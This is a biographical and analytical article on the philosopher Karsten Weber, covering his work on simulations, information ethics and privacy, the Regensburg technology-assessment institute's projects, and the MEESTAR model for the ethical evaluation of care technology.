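# Karsten Weber: career and work in the philosophy and assessment of technology

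## Training, early posts and work on information ethics

Karsten Weber (born 1967) is a German philosopher who has been a professor of technology assessment at OTH Regensburg, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria, since October 2022. He co-directs the university's Institute for Social Research and Technology Assessment (IST).

Technology assessment is research on the likely social, ethical and political effects of a technology, meant to inform its design or regulation. It became Weber's main teaching subject in 2013, when he came to Regensburg. For about fourteen years before that, he published mainly on the philosophy of science and on information ethics, the study of moral questions about producing, sharing, withholding and controlling information. His career also includes a habilitation, the qualification after the doctorate that traditionally entitles a scholar to teach a subject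 independently at a university, and an honorary professorship. An honorary professor (*Honorarprofessor*) teaches at a university without holding a chair there.

### From software to philosophy

According to his CV, Weber began a degree in computer science at the University of Karlsruhe in the winter of 1986/87 and left in early 1989. He then trained as an IT business specialist (*EDV-Kaufmann*), passed the examination in February 1991, and worked for private companies in software development and system administration until 1995. While still working, he enrolled at Karlsruhe again in the winter of 1993/94 to study philosophy, computer science and sociology. He received his Magister, then the usual first degree in the German humanities, in March 1996. He also wrote online software documentation and web pages for Siemens as a freelancer until 1999.

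He stayed in Karlsruhe for two research jobs, one of them in a project on depictions of violence in the media, and received his doctorate in February 1999. That year he moved to the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), where he worked until 2008 at a chair for the philosophical foundations of cultural analysis. He completed his habilitation there on 15 December 2003. He received the right to teach philosophy, with the title *Privatdozent*, on 20 April 2004, when he gave an inaugural lecture on consciousness in analytic philosophy and in contemporary films. This later date is probably why *Karsten Weber*, an author note from Frank & Timme, one of his publishers, gives 2004 as the year of the habilitation.

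Weber's CV does not list the titles of his doctoral and habilitation theses. Two of his books, published in 1999 and 2005, came out close to the dates of his doctorate and habilitation and may be those theses, but this is a guess.

From the mid-2000s, Weber's posts overlapped. He was professor of philosophy at the University of Opole in Poland from 2006 to 2012. From 2008 to early 2011 he was also a guest professor at the Technical University of Berlin, first for information ethics and data protection and then as stand-in for the professorship in computing and society. He has been honorary professor of culture and technology at the Brandenburg University of Technology (BTU) Cottbus-Senftenberg since the winter of 2007/08. Between 2011 and 2016 he was also acting holder of BTU's chair of general engineering science (*Allgemeine Technikwissenschaften*). He began teaching at Regensburg in 2013,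 before that appointment ended.

### Whether a simulation can explain anything

Weber's 1999 book, *Simulation und Erklärung* ("Simulation and Explanation"), belongs to the philosophy of science. It concerns whether someone who writes a program that reproduces a social process, such as a population dividing into ranks or an economy taking off, has explained that process or only built something that behaves like it. Weber returned to this question in the trial lecture for his habilitation, on the epistemological status of simulations, and in two articles of 2007. In *Simulation in the Social Sciences* (2007), he grants that simulations are powerful tools in fields as different as cosmology and economics, then discusses their methodological problems. He examines these problems through historical cases in a companion article, *Erklärung historischer Abläufe mit Computersimulationen* (2007) ("Explaining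 historical processes with computer simulations").

The companion article begins with the computer game *Civilization*, in which a player leads a people from the Stone Age to the present. The game is crude, but its populations grow only when they have enough resources, and some inventions require others. So one might hope that a much more detailed model of this kind would give historians a microscope for the past, or even a time machine.

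Weber judges this hope by the deductive-nomological scheme of explanation, which comes from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In this scheme, one explains an event E by deducing it from initial conditions A₁, …, Aₘ and laws G₁, …, Gₙ. If the laws are only statistical, E follows with a certain probability. A simulation fits the scheme fairly easily. The starting values of its parameters serve as the conditions, the rules by which its agents (the simulated people) behave serve as the laws, and the output should match E. When E is a past event, it is known to have happened, so only the conditions and the laws are uncertain.

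Weber's argument then comes to something like this:

1. A simulation explains a real historical event only if its conditions and rules agree with the historical facts.
2. Many different combinations of conditions and rules may produce the same event in a simulation.
3. The simulation does not single out the combination that was actual.
4. Therefore a simulation that produces the event has not, by that alone, explained it.

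Weber's argument depends mostly on premise 2, which he supports with a case from archaeology. Steven Mithen had described a simulation of hunters at the end of the last Ice Age, built to explain why the proportions of three large game species vary among the bones at sites in southern Sweden and south-west Germany. The bones are solid evidence, but the initial make-up of the fauna is an estimate. The rules are conjectures about how people spent the day, hunted, passed on information and reacted to changes around them. One source for such conjectures is the observation of present-day communities that are assumed to live in a similar way, an assumption Mithen himself warned may be false. If a researcher changes the estimate of the fauna, a matching change in the rules can make the simulation reproduce the observed proportions again. The simulation therefore tests the estimate and the rules only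 in combination, and it can produce a set of plausible pairs, each giving a possible account of the past.

John Komlos and Marc Artzrouni admitted to setting several parameters arbitrarily in their simulation of the Industrial Revolution, but found that reasonable changes made no serious difference. They concluded that slow and steady accumulation of capital could lead to a sudden leap in growth. Weber objects that every setting of the parameters is one more possible history, and that stability across the settings does not make the underlying assumptions true. This seems right as far as it goes, since a curve that all the settings produce cannot show which setting was the real one. But Weber passes over rather quickly the fact that the leap in the model occurs without a sudden wave of inventions, which challenges the view that such a wave is required. This is a modest result about what is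 possible, and it does not depend on the parameters being true.

Simplicity is a further difficulty. Klaus Troitzsch conceded that his simulation of technological change, which had three kinds of production (hunting and gathering, farming, industry), was far from realistic. But he feared that with further refinements nobody would be able to follow what the program was doing while it ran. Weber sees this as a dilemma, because a simple model leaves out what presumably drove events, such as individual creativity, popular resentment of a technology, or political decisions on research funding, while a complex one is hard to follow and hard to validate, that is, to check whether it represents the intended piece of reality.

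Weber considers at length the objection that a model complex enough to cover every relevant aspect of a period might narrow down the possible histories at least as well as historians' ordinary methods do. He mentions a project by Jim Doran and colleagues that simulated populations of roughly 30,000 to 15,000 years ago. Its agents had elementary cognitive abilities, and it came closer to a possible real course of events than the simpler models did. Weber replies that no experiment, simulated or otherwise, finally settles which theory is true. Observations already depend on theory, and simulation results also depend on design. A programmer has to decide whether time runs in steps or continuously, and whether the simulated world has edges or closes on itself like a sphere or a torus, and these choices affect the outcome. When a simulation fails to match history, the fault may therefore lie in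 the design rather than the hypothesis, and nobody can tell which, because the evidence only tests the two together.

This reply may not meet the objection. The objector asked for parity with ordinary historical methods, and Weber concedes that traditional tests cannot finally refute a theory either. That leaves the dependence on design, which creates a problem for his own conclusion. He recommends simulations as a heuristic for weeding out unrealistic hypotheses, but if a mismatch never shows whether the hypothesis or the design is at fault, it is hard to see how this could work. Weber responds by weakening the claim. Where the initial conditions have empirical support, or at least rest on well-tried assumptions of plausibility, he holds that a mismatch gives good reason to *question* a hypothesis, though not to discard it. On that reading, his position is consistent and fairly cautious.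 Although a simulation returns no more than its makers put in, they can use it to find connections between their assumptions that they had not noticed.

### Access, codes and privacy

Weber was also writing on information ethics, at first with people from Karlsruhe. His *Publikationsliste* (list of publications) includes an article from 2000 whose title asks whether we need an information ethics at all. In 2001 he published *Bausteine zu einer neuen Informationsethik* ("Building Blocks for a New Information Ethics"), written with the philosophers Helmut F. Spinner and Michael Nagenborg. In 2002 the three edited a volume on kinds of knowledge and the orders and regimes that govern them, as a contribution to what they called the Karlsruhe approach to integrated knowledge research. In his own chapter, Weber argues that having the "right" technical architecture is not enough. He later wrote with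 Nagenborg about identity on the internet (2004), the need for a new paradigm in media ethics as media providers change (2005), and surveillance through ubiquitous computing (2007).

Weber's monograph *Das Recht auf Informationszugang* ("The Right of Access to Information", 2005) is about who may have access to which information. Its publisher, Frank & Timme, described his subjects in those years as the protection of civil rights and the fair distribution of basic goods, and a right of access involves both. As a civil right, it is defensive and means that nobody may stop a person from informing herself, while as a share in a basic good it obliges others to provide the information or the means of reaching it. Unlike the defensive right, this claim on others assumes that information is a basic good, something people need whatever else they may want, and that society owes its members a fair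 share of such goods. Weber had already treated unequal access to the internet as a matter of justice in a 2004 essay, "Digital Divide? Information Justice!"

An obvious objection is that a claim to information requires someone to meet it. If a library, a publisher or a state has to supply information, somebody has to pay, and authors and the people whom the information concerns may have rights against its release. Filipović (2009) also examined how the two kinds of rights are related in *Die Informationsfreiheit und der Zusammenhang von Abwehr- und Anspruchsrechten*, a formal response to a later paper by Weber on ethics in the networked economy. Weber seems to have been aware of the costs, since he gave a lecture in 2005 on "the price of freedom of information".

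The conflict between access and ownership had become a mass phenomenon in copyright, and Weber studied it empirically. With the sociologist Sonja Haug he published *Kaufen, Tauschen, Teilen* ("Buying, Swapping, Sharing", 2002), a book on music on the internet, followed in 2003 by a two-part study based on an online survey. Weber and Haug compared swapping among friends with swapping in online exchanges, and asked how far the norm of reciprocity, that whoever takes should also give, influenced behaviour in each. The comparison is useful because friends meet again and remember who never contributes, whereas a stranger on a file-sharing network can download without offering anything and face no reproach. A purely self-interested user would therefore take without giving, so if people share anyway, some norm or other motive must be at work. The research also connects to Weber's work on simulation,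 whether or not he intended it. He objected that agent-based models assume the beliefs and aims of the people they represent, which hardly anyone can check in historical cases, whereas researchers can at least ask living internet users about theirs. He and Haug also drew on their findings for "Confrontation or Compromise?", an article on the ethics of copyright conflicts.

If neither law nor mutual obligation settles how people treat information, a profession may try to bind its own members with a code of ethics. In "Grenzen von Ethikcodizes" ("Limits of Codes of Ethics", 2002), Weber examined what such codes are for and whether they can achieve it, according to the editors' preface (*Vorwort*) to that issue of the philosophy journal *Kriterion*. He was working on a code himself at the time. The German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik, GI) had published ethical guidelines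 in 1994 and updated them in 2004, according to Kleinen's *Exercise 01*, a course page for computing students in Berlin. Weber was one of the twelve members of the society's working group on responsibility who signed the draft of the new version in 2003, and he reported on the revision in the journal *Ethica*. He also served as spokesperson of the society's group on computer science and ethics.

Weber bases his case for guidelines on the observation that information technology changes how people behave well beyond the workplace, while those who develop and use it commonly refuse responsibility for the consequences. For that to change, developers and users have to become more sensitive to the effects of their own conduct, and a code may help. But developers who reject responsibility have little reason to read a code, so the guidelines will mostly reach people who were already worried. A code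 could give those people something to appeal to when an employer wants them to act otherwise, but it would need the backing of an institution. Weber kept returning to this difficulty. In 2003 he asked whether guidelines should prescribe content or procedure, and in 2009 he critically examined search engine companies' self-regulation through codes, under a title that quotes Google's motto "Don't be evil". By 2014 he was arguing that media ethics should be grounded in political philosophy rather than treated as a professional ethics, which means relying on rights and public rules instead of practitioners' consciences. The GI has kept its guidelines and revised them again, as a member recalls in *Ein persönliches Wort zum Schluss*, a piece from FIfF, an association of socially critical computer professionals.

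Rafael Capurro, a philosopher and one of the best-known figures in information ethics, was another of the twelve signatories. In June 2005 he and Weber edited an issue on information ethics for the magazine of the Computer Society of India. A year later, Weber co-edited a journal issue on ethics in robotics.

Weber worked most on privacy between 2004 and 2007, when he led a subproject on privacy in the internet economy funded by the federal research ministry. His main partner on the subject was the media scholar Ricarda Drüeke. They wrote on the need to differentiate between privacy and data protection issues (2005) and, with A. Schulz, on mobile devices in public spaces (2007). They also weighed privacy against digital rights management, the technical locks on copyrighted files (2006). These locks involve both access and privacy, because a lock that opens only for authorised readers needs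 some information about who is reading. Weber and Drüeke later worked together on political communication on the web, the fragmentation of the public sphere, and the regulation of search engines.

In the autumn of 2006 Weber published "The Next Step", on invasions of privacy by biometrics and implanted information technology. The title refers to the move from devices that people carry to features of the body and devices inside it. A person can leave a phone at home but can hardly leave her fingerprints or an implant there, so she loses the simplest defence against being tracked. The argument assumes that people can claim privacy against others, and Weber treats privacy as a negative right, a right to be left alone. Adherents of "post-privacy" drew the opposite conclusion from the same technical facts. They argued that if people are losing control over their personal data anyway, they should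 stop demanding it and learn to live with openness. But people can still have a right that has become hard to enforce, and in 2013 Weber rejected post-privacy as the wrong answer to a pressing problem.

A harder case for his view is one with no intruder. In 2007 he had studied how people use mobile devices within personal relationships, with Drüeke, Haug and W. Keller, under the title "Trust is good, control is better?" Partners, or parents and children, may have agreed that one will check up on the other, and a right to be left alone is of little use to someone who has waived it to keep the peace at home.

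## The Regensburg institute, its research and his present roles

After 2013 Weber did much of his research in teams with engineers, nurses, physicians and survey researchers. Most of these teams included Sonja Haug, with whom he had surveyed people who shared music a decade earlier.

### Posts and the founding of the institute

According to his OTH Regensburg staff page, *Prof. Dr. phil. habil. Karsten Weber*, Weber began there as a lecturer with mainly teaching duties (2013 to 2016) and was then a research associate in the faculty of applied natural and cultural sciences until 2022. Since 1 October 2022 he has been professor of technology assessment for AI-supported mobility in the faculty of computer science and mathematics. The local news site Regensburger Nachrichten reported that this research professorship was the first of three that the university won in an AI competition run by the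 state of Bavaria.

He has also co-directed the IST since 2013. The institute was founded in July 2012 with Haug as head, according to the *Forschungsbericht 2012* ("Research Report 2012") of Hochschule Regensburg, as the university was then called. Weber was still in Cottbus at the time and worked closely with the institute on technology assessment. The institute celebrated its tenth anniversary in June 2022, which fits a 2012 founding.

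Haug brought the social research. The institute's first projects included a survey of Regensburg's citizens about cultural policy and a report on the integration of migrants. Weber's early topics were the ethics of assistive systems for older people and geocaching, a game in which players use GPS to find containers others have hidden. The geocaching study was about how norms arise in virtual communities, which was also a question in the music survey. By the anniversary, the institute had completed or begun 53 projects worth 5.3 million euros in total.

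### Inside a technical project

Haug told Regensburger Nachrichten that public bodies pay for most of this work, though the institute also accepts commissions from companies and administrations. The drug company TEVA, for example, funded a study of counselling for patients with multiple sclerosis. More often a ministry offers money for a field of technology, and engineers and social scientists apply for it together. The institute then contributes ELSA research, which covers ethical, legal and social aspects and is carried out within the technical project while it runs.

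EVEKT, a project on smart electricity meters that ran from July 2022 to August 2025, followed this pattern. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs funded the project to develop a web application that would show households their electricity use and help them reduce it. The technical university in Nuremberg led the project, the company Eniano built the application, lawyers at the University of Regensburg examined data protection, and Haug and Weber's institute did the social research. The Nuremberg team's final report, *EVEKT* (Koutrouveli, Dettelbacher and colleagues, 2025), describes how these parts fitted together.

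The Nuremberg engineers first wrote ten scenarios. In the simplest, a household could see its electricity consumption on a screen. Others added software that broke consumption down by appliance, tips for saving electricity or money, or push notifications. In the most far-reaching, appliances switched on automatically when solar power or cheap electricity was available. The Regensburg researchers built these scenarios into a questionnaire for a representative population survey. They used the answers to divide users into groups and work out what would keep each group motivated. The partners then used the results to define the application's basic functions. They wanted to keep users from tiring of the technology and to avoid the rebound effect, in which people who have saved energy feel free to use more. The Regensburg team also advised on the wording and content of the tips.

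ELSA research can change a design, but in this case only within fairly narrow limits, because the engineers had fixed the options before anyone asked the public about them. The partners carried out all seven scenarios they had planned for the project and only checked whether the other three were feasible. The survey therefore seems to have influenced how the application addressed its users more than what it could do. The project also had criteria for stopping early. Without considering whether people wanted the scenarios, the Nuremberg team concluded that none of these criteria applied, because every scenario was technically and economically feasible.

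The partners also had little time to revise the application in response to what residents thought. They tested it in a terrace of eight houses in Herzogenaurach, where meters had recorded consumption every 15 minutes since 2017. Five households agreed to take an active part, and three of them received measuring sockets for their appliances. Staff changes and a switch to different radio technology delayed the sockets until February 2024, and the application went live only in the first quarter of 2025.

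Koutrouveli and colleagues measured a 7% fall in both electricity consumption and base load, the amount a household draws all the time. They took this as confirmation of four earlier studies from German-speaking countries, but those studies had found savings anywhere from 1% to 13.9%, so most positive results would have fallen within that range. They also compared a few households only with their own past, so they could not separate the effect of the application from that of, say, a new refrigerator. Residents did not noticeably shift their use of appliances to other times of day. The team attributes this partly to the shared solar panels, because no resident is directly rewarded for running the washing machine when the sun shines.

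The institute presented its results in journal articles and in its own report, as the partners had agreed that each would write one. In one article, Vetter, Haug and Weber (2025) examine the public's data protection worries about smart meters. These worries have a technical basis, since the project's software could pick out refrigerators and freezers from a household's total consumption with more than 90% accuracy, and such readings can presumably also show when nobody is at home.

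### Whether such research serves acceptance

At the anniversary Weber said that designing technology around people and values contributes economically as well as socially, because such technology "meets with more acceptance" among potential users. The 2012 research report had also listed questions of acceptance as a focus of the institute's technology assessment. If the funders are paying for acceptance, the social scientists may end up finding out what people dislike so that the developers can present the same product more agreeably. Marketing departments also sort users into groups and look for the right motivator for each.

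Weber has remarked that nobody can simply develop technology any more and then see what happens. This is a reason to involve social researchers early, but it does not remove the suspicion, because early involvement is useful to sellers too. A better reply would separate acceptance from acceptability. A survey can establish how many people would use a smart meter, but not whether anyone may expect them to, which is a moral question. Researchers who keep the two apart can report that people accept something they have good reason to refuse, or the reverse. The separate final reports in EVEKT help here, because they allow the institute to publish an unwelcome result without the engineers' agreement. Still, an institute that depends largely on project funding has little incentive to advise against projects.

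Surveys not tied to a particular product are less exposed to this pressure. In 2020 Haug, Weber and the survey methodologist Rainer Schnell studied willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19, using a representative telephone survey and interviews. The same three, with C. Dotter and G. Raptis, published "Sharing health data for research purposes" in *BMC Health Services Research* in 2025, based on a survey of the German population. It probably came out of a project on privacy and health data that ran from 2021 to 2023. People who dislike handing over personal data may also decline to answer such surveys, in which case the results will overstate the population's willingness to share.

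Also in 2025, E. Currle, Haug and Weber published a population survey on the use of AI in taking a patient's history (symptoms, earlier illnesses and medication). Weber had previously led a project on how the people involved view AI-supported medical decisions, in cooperation with a group developing image analysis. Acceptance of one of these uses is poor evidence for acceptance of the other, because many patients will never notice software that analyses images in the background, whereas a system that takes their history may question them directly.

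### What technology assessment can achieve

Weber formed his view of the field well before he came to Regensburg. He presented it in *Ethik in der Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("Ethics in Technology Assessment", 2007), a lecture at a conference in Nanjing, China.

Weber thinks it would be odd to blame James Watt for climate change, because Watt and the other developers of the steam engine lacked the knowledge and scientific tools to foresee it. Many people contributed small steps without coordination, often to solve a local problem such as pumping water out of a mine. People who build a coal-fired power station today have no such excuse, because science has established how burning coal warms the climate and damages lungs. He infers that people who assess technology have a duty to gather as much information as possible and to see that it is acted on. He thinks this duty holds under any morality,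 since knowingly causing avoidable harm to others is considered wrong everywhere.

It is less clear how far such knowledge reaches. Weber uses the deductive-nomological scheme, which he had earlier applied to simulations, to derive future events from present conditions and known laws. He says this works only if we know the conditions completely and precisely. Later in the lecture he says we never have all the information about the future and do not know what we are missing. Taken strictly, these two claims rule out any forecast of a technology's effects, and therefore also rule out technology assessment.

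He needs a weaker aim, and his later remarks suggest one. When he took up his professorship in 2022, he told Regensburger Nachrichten that self-driving buses might greatly improve public transport in the countryside, but that better connections might also encourage urban sprawl. He said that preventing sprawl requires knowing which factors would contribute to it. One can know what would happen if certain factors were present without having a complete description of the world. He accordingly writes of anticipating plausible possible futures in the abstract of *Eine kurze Geschichte der Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("A Short History of Technology Assessment"), a lecture he gave in Leipzig in the winter of 2025/26.

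Even if an assessment could predict a technology's effects perfectly, someone would still have to decide which of them count as harm. An assessment may establish that a new power station will emit ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Whether the station is still worth building depends on how one weighs clean air and a stable climate against prosperity, medical care and education, and on whether they can be weighed on a single scale. Karsten Weber concludes that technology assessment cannot meet the sociologist Max Weber's demand that science abstain from value judgements.

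In EVEKT, an application gave households a score for their carbon emissions. The engineers calculated it from the local electricity mix. Using each household's electricity contract would have given customers with a green tariff a score of zero and removed a reason for them to save electricity. The choice is defensible, but it means the score reflects a judgement about how people should behave, even though it looks like a measurement.

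Weber denies that dependence on values leads to relativism. He relies on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different moral and religious convictions agree on common political rules, each for their own reasons. Every citizen must in principle have a voice in making these rules, both for the sake of legitimacy and because citizens know things that experts do not, which an assessment would otherwise miss. The institute's surveys are a good way to gather this knowledge, but they contribute much less to legitimacy, since people who rate ten scenarios in a questionnaire have no part in deciding which one to build.

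Weber considers three versions of a precautionary principle for harms that nobody can foresee. A ban on all acts with a high risk of harm would forbid competitive sport and space flight. A ban covering only risks that people do not run voluntarily would allow sport, but Weber thinks it would leave non-smokers in a pub unprotected, because the smokers around them act voluntarily. Requiring the consent of everyone affected would protect the non-smokers, but a single objector could then stop anything, and it is often impossible to say who will be affected.

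At that point he stops looking for a wording and keeps only the intuition that people must be prepared for consequences they could not have imagined. A further problem, which he does not raise, is that all three wordings apply to acts with a *high* risk, yet he wants the principle for cases in which nobody can estimate the risk. In those cases, nobody could use any of the wordings to decide what to do. Weber admits that his principles are less clear than would be desirable and give only a direction.

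### Cybersecurity, decision support and warfare

CANVAS, an EU project on cybersecurity and values, involved many of the same conflicts. Eleven partners from seven European countries worked on it between 2016 and 2019, and Weber led the part on health care and ethics. The EU funded it as a support action, a type of grant meant more for bringing people together than for new research. Much of Weber's part therefore consisted of meetings, including an international conference funded by the Brocher Foundation in Switzerland in June 2017 and a workshop in Regensburg in May 2018.

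Security is difficult in health care because protecting a patient's data can conflict with treating the patient. A strict password rule keeps strangers out of a medical record, but it may also keep out an emergency doctor who needs to know about an allergy. In a 2019 talk, Weber called the relationship between ethics and cybersecurity in health care "uneasy", and in 2021 he lectured on whether their conflicting aims are a zero-sum game or both can gain.

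In 2020 he also co-edited an issue on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure for *TATuP*, the German journal for technology assessment in theory and practice. He sits on the journal's advisory board and has repeatedly been a guest editor. In 2024 he and D. Schneider edited an issue on AI for decision support, which covers possible futures, social impacts, regulation and ethical problems. Its subtitle also includes the term "agency constellations", which refers to how people and systems share in an action. This matters for responsibility because a doctor or official who follows a system's advice has formally made the decision but may have had little practical chance to disagree.

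Weber and Markus Bresinsky edited the 2026 issue, "Technology Assessment and Future Warfare", which returns to the field's military origins. According to the abstract of Weber's Leipzig lecture, many methods of technology assessment go back to techniques developed for military purposes during and after the Second World War, such as operations research, simulation and game theory. His best-known example is Herman Kahn, who estimated the consequences of an all-out nuclear exchange. In the West, the field moved away from these roots in the 1960s and 1970s. Weber adds that its standing is still disputed, including whether it supports or endangers democracy and whether it is useful or merely slows technical progress.

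### Present roles

As of November 2026, OTH Regensburg lists Weber as co-director of the IST, sustainability officer of his faculty and deputy ombudsperson for good scholarly practice. He has headed a laboratory for technology assessment and applied ethics since 2018 and belongs to the university's centre for artificial intelligence. His current projects include one on autonomous transport in rural areas, related to his example of the buses, and one with Debora Frommeld on how AI affects the way people see their bodies.

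Since 2018 he has been one of three directors of the Regensburg Center of Health Sciences and Technology. The centre's work includes funding research at the university on health and health technology. It paid for the telephone survey on vaccination, the project on sharing health data, and a study of what patients expect from deep brain stimulation, a treatment with electrodes implanted in the brain.

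Outside Regensburg, Weber remains an honorary professor in Cottbus and a member of the German Informatics Society. He also belongs to the Network for Technology Assessment and advises a Polish journal on media and culture.

His most influential outside post is probably on the Joint Ethics Commission of Bavarian Universities (GEHBa), which serves the state's universities of applied sciences. The commission reviews planned studies and issues ethics votes, opinions on whether a study is ethically acceptable, which journals and funders often require. It handled more than 350 votes in its first five years, 150 of them in 2024, according to *350 Ethikvoten und Modellcharakter für ganz Deutschland* (2025), a statement by the universities' association, Hochschule Bayern. The commission also helps researchers write their applications, offers an online course, and advises on "dual use" research, whose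 results could serve harmful as well as peaceful ends.

The CV on Weber's staff page lists him as one of three spokespersons there since 2020, while the page's list of positions calls him deputy spokesperson. Hochschule Bayern names Julia Krumme, Weber and Walter Swoboda as spokespersons without ranking them, and the biography for the Leipzig lecture also lists him as one of three. "One of three spokespersons" is therefore the better description, though the commission may rank them internally.

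## Care technology: the MEESTAR model and its use on robots

Weber wrote about privacy on phones and search engines before he turned to the homes of older people, where privacy is harder to protect because a sensor that can report a fall has to monitor a person all day. Such sensors are one kind of age-appropriate assistive system, a term that also covers alarms, robots and software meant to help older people live independently. To judge these systems, Weber helped to develop MEESTAR, a model for assessing the ethical problems of a technology together with the people and organisations that use it.

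### A study for the research ministry

In 2012 the German research ministry was funding a series of projects on assistive systems, which already had accompanying legal and economic studies. An ethical study ran from January to October that year. Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues published the results in *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme* (2013) ("Ethical Questions in the Area of Age-Appropriate Assistive Systems"). An English version, *Model for the Ethical Evaluation of Socio-technical Arrangements*, followed in March 2015. MEESTAR is an acronym of the German form of that title.

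Arne Manzeschke, a theologian at the University of Munich, led the study, and Elisabeth Rother worked at the same institute. Heiner Fangerau, a physician, was at the institute for the history, theory and ethics of medicine in Ulm. Weber was still in Cottbus. The report does not credit its chapters to individual authors. Its account of privacy as a negative freedom closely resembles Weber's earlier work, and its pages on how medicine shapes the image of old age draw on Fangerau's. Weber and Fangerau may have drafted these respective parts, but this is a guess.

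The team examined the ministry's current projects, interviewed experts and held focus groups. It was trying to counter the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new, but the technology is hard to change by the time they are clear. Manzeschke and colleagues therefore wanted a tool that developers, care providers and users could apply themselves, and reapply as circumstances changed.

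Manzeschke, Fangerau and Weber also ran a week-long seminar on the subject in Ulm in July 2013. The resulting volume opens with *Altersgerechte Assistenzsysteme* (2015), an outline of the problem by Weber and Debora Frommeld, who later became his main partner on care robots. The preface gives Uta Bittner much of the credit for securing the ministry's funding for the seminar.

### The grid

MEESTAR applies to an arrangement rather than a device. A particular person, with her own relatives and carers, needs a particular kind of help and gets it from people and machines together. A group judges this arrangement in seven dimensions:

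- **Care:** taking on concern, decisions and responsibility for a person as far as she can no longer manage them herself. The difficulty is to say when this becomes tutelage.
- **Self-determination:** deciding and acting for oneself, with support where an illness such as dementia puts the usual criteria in doubt.
- **Safety:** protection from harm, and also the feeling of being safe, which a system may increase without reducing any danger.
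- **Justice:** who gets access to the system, and who pays for it.
- **Privacy:** a protected sphere around a person, which includes more than control over her data.
- **Participation:** access to the rights, goods and company that let a person live among others.
- **Self-understanding:** how people see and value themselves, for example as old, healthy or ill.

For each dimension, the group chooses one of four levels. At level I, the system raises no ethical concern. At level II, it is ethically sensitive, but people can take account of this in practice. At level III, it either needs permanent attention or should not be introduced. At level IV, the group rejects it.

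The group also looks at each dimension from three perspectives. The individual perspective concerns the people directly involved, and the organisational one concerns bodies such as companies, which are also responsible for what they do. The social perspective concerns how people want to live together and what they owe each other. Seven dimensions and three perspectives make 21 cells, each with its own level.

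Manzeschke and colleagues recommend a workshop with members from several disciplines. The participants first need details, such as who pays for the system, how reliably it works, which data it transmits and who helps in an emergency. They then take one dimension and one perspective at a time, assign a level, and look for changes that would reduce the problem. One guiding question is whether any single feature is so troubling that nobody should install the system. The group does not add up the levels, because Manzeschke and colleagues regard ethical evaluation as qualitative. The group's judgement holds only for a limited time. An aid that relieves someone of daily tasks may eventually cause her to lose the skills she needs to live alone, a reversal that Manzeschke and colleagues call a tipping point.

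The levels come from a scheme by Hacker and others for judging genetic interventions in human beings, which tries to define an unproblematic case and separate it from increasingly problematic ones. In the focus groups on assistive systems, participants always used the higher levels too, and the authors think a plain level I is unlikely in practice.

MEESTAR has no positive levels because the minimum requirement is that a system does little or no harm. This prevents a supplier from offsetting an intrusion with a convenience. But the report also allows a small harm if the people affected consent and the benefit outweighs the harm. Applying this exception requires weighing benefits against harms, and the grid has no place for that.

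The report adds fifteen guidelines for those who build and sell such systems. A system should make a decision only if the user has agreed to that step beforehand, and the user should in principle be able to switch it off. Customers should be able to try a system thoroughly before they commit, and to leave the contract if they later feel watched.

### Telepresence robots after a stroke

From 2019 to 2023 Weber led TePUS, a project on telepresence robots for stroke patients. A telepresence robot is a mobile screen and camera steered from a distance, through which a nurse or therapist can visit a patient. The Bavarian health ministry funded the project as part of its DeinHaus 4.0 programme in the Upper Palatinate, the region around Regensburg. Weber's team also did the ELSA research.

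According to Frommeld, Haug and colleagues in *Telepräsenzroboter in der Schlaganfallrehabilitation* (2022) ("Telepresence Robots in Stroke Rehabilitation"), the study addressed patients, relatives, professional carers, therapists and health insurers. The aim was to widen outpatient treatment with nursing and therapy at a distance. Haug, Currle and colleagues described the design of the social research in a working paper of February 2022, *Telepräsenzroboter für die Pflege und Unterstützung von Schlaganfallpatientinnen und -patienten*. The researchers followed patients and relatives over time to find out what made them accept the robots and want to use them. Frommeld and Weber also interviewed people about using and refusing the robots. The refusals matter because researchers who interview only people who let a robot into their home learn little about the reasons against it.

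Some participants seem to have grown fond of the robot. The title of Currle and Haug's chapter on the participants' views quotes someone, presumably a patient, as saying "Ich werde den Burschen vermissen" ("I will miss the lad"). MEESTAR has no level for the pleasure of having the robot around, though losing it when a trial ends might well count as a harm.

Frommeld and Weber published the results of a MEESTAR survey on telepresence robots in 2024. It covered informing patients, risk and the use of data, according to OTH Regensburg's *Publikationsliste*. Using a survey departs from the approach of 2013, when, according to that year's report, a judgement gained the necessary depth only if people in a group confronted each other's arguments. But a survey may reach people who would say little in a workshop, including stroke patients with aphasia. This loss of language also makes informed consent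 difficult, because a patient may understand an explanation only in part or be unable to ask about it.

An invented case shows how the grid would apply to such a robot. A man with aphasia lives alone in a village. A speech therapist wants to visit him by robot every day, and his daughter wants to use the robot too. The ratings below are illustrations from the individual perspective, not results of the TePUS survey.

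| Dimension | What the group might note | Illustrative level |
|---|---|---|
| Care | He gets therapy daily, but his daughter may visit less often | II |
| Self-determination | He cannot always refuse a call in words | III |
| Safety | He might trip over the robot, or the connection might fail during an exercise | II |
| Justice | The trial is free, but he may have to pay afterwards | II |
| Privacy | The caller can drive the camera into his bedroom | III |
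| Participation | Friends can call, but they may stop coming in person | II |
| Self-understanding | The robot reminds him every day that he is a patient | II |

The group can then work on the two issues it rated at level III. The engineers could make the robot stay at its charging station, with a shutter over the camera, until the man presses a large button. The group might then lower both ratings to II and agree to check every few months that he still understands the button. If the supplier insisted on having the robot drive in unannounced and on recording the camera footage, most groups would presumably choose level IV.

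Other problems appear only from the other perspectives. The camera at the therapist's end films an employee at work, and the guidelines extend data protection to staff. For society, part of the difficulty is that, according to the report, thinly populated regions lacked fast data connections, although remote visits would save the longest journeys there.

Suppose the daughter wants to drive the robot in without his consent whenever he doesn't answer, in case he has fallen. He objects. She puts care first and he puts self-determination first, and both ratings are reasonable.

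### Objections and MEESTAR²

According to the 2013 report, such conflicts are to be expected, and the group has to negotiate them afresh each time. The report contains no voting rule and no ranking of the dimensions. Weber later regarded this as a shortcoming for designers, who have to choose one design. In *Extended Model for Ethical Evaluation*, Weber (2018) suggests that participants rank the dimensions and justify the ranking to each other, with part of the order set by law. This would at least make their reasons explicit, though the father and daughter in the invented case would probably disagree about the ranking too.

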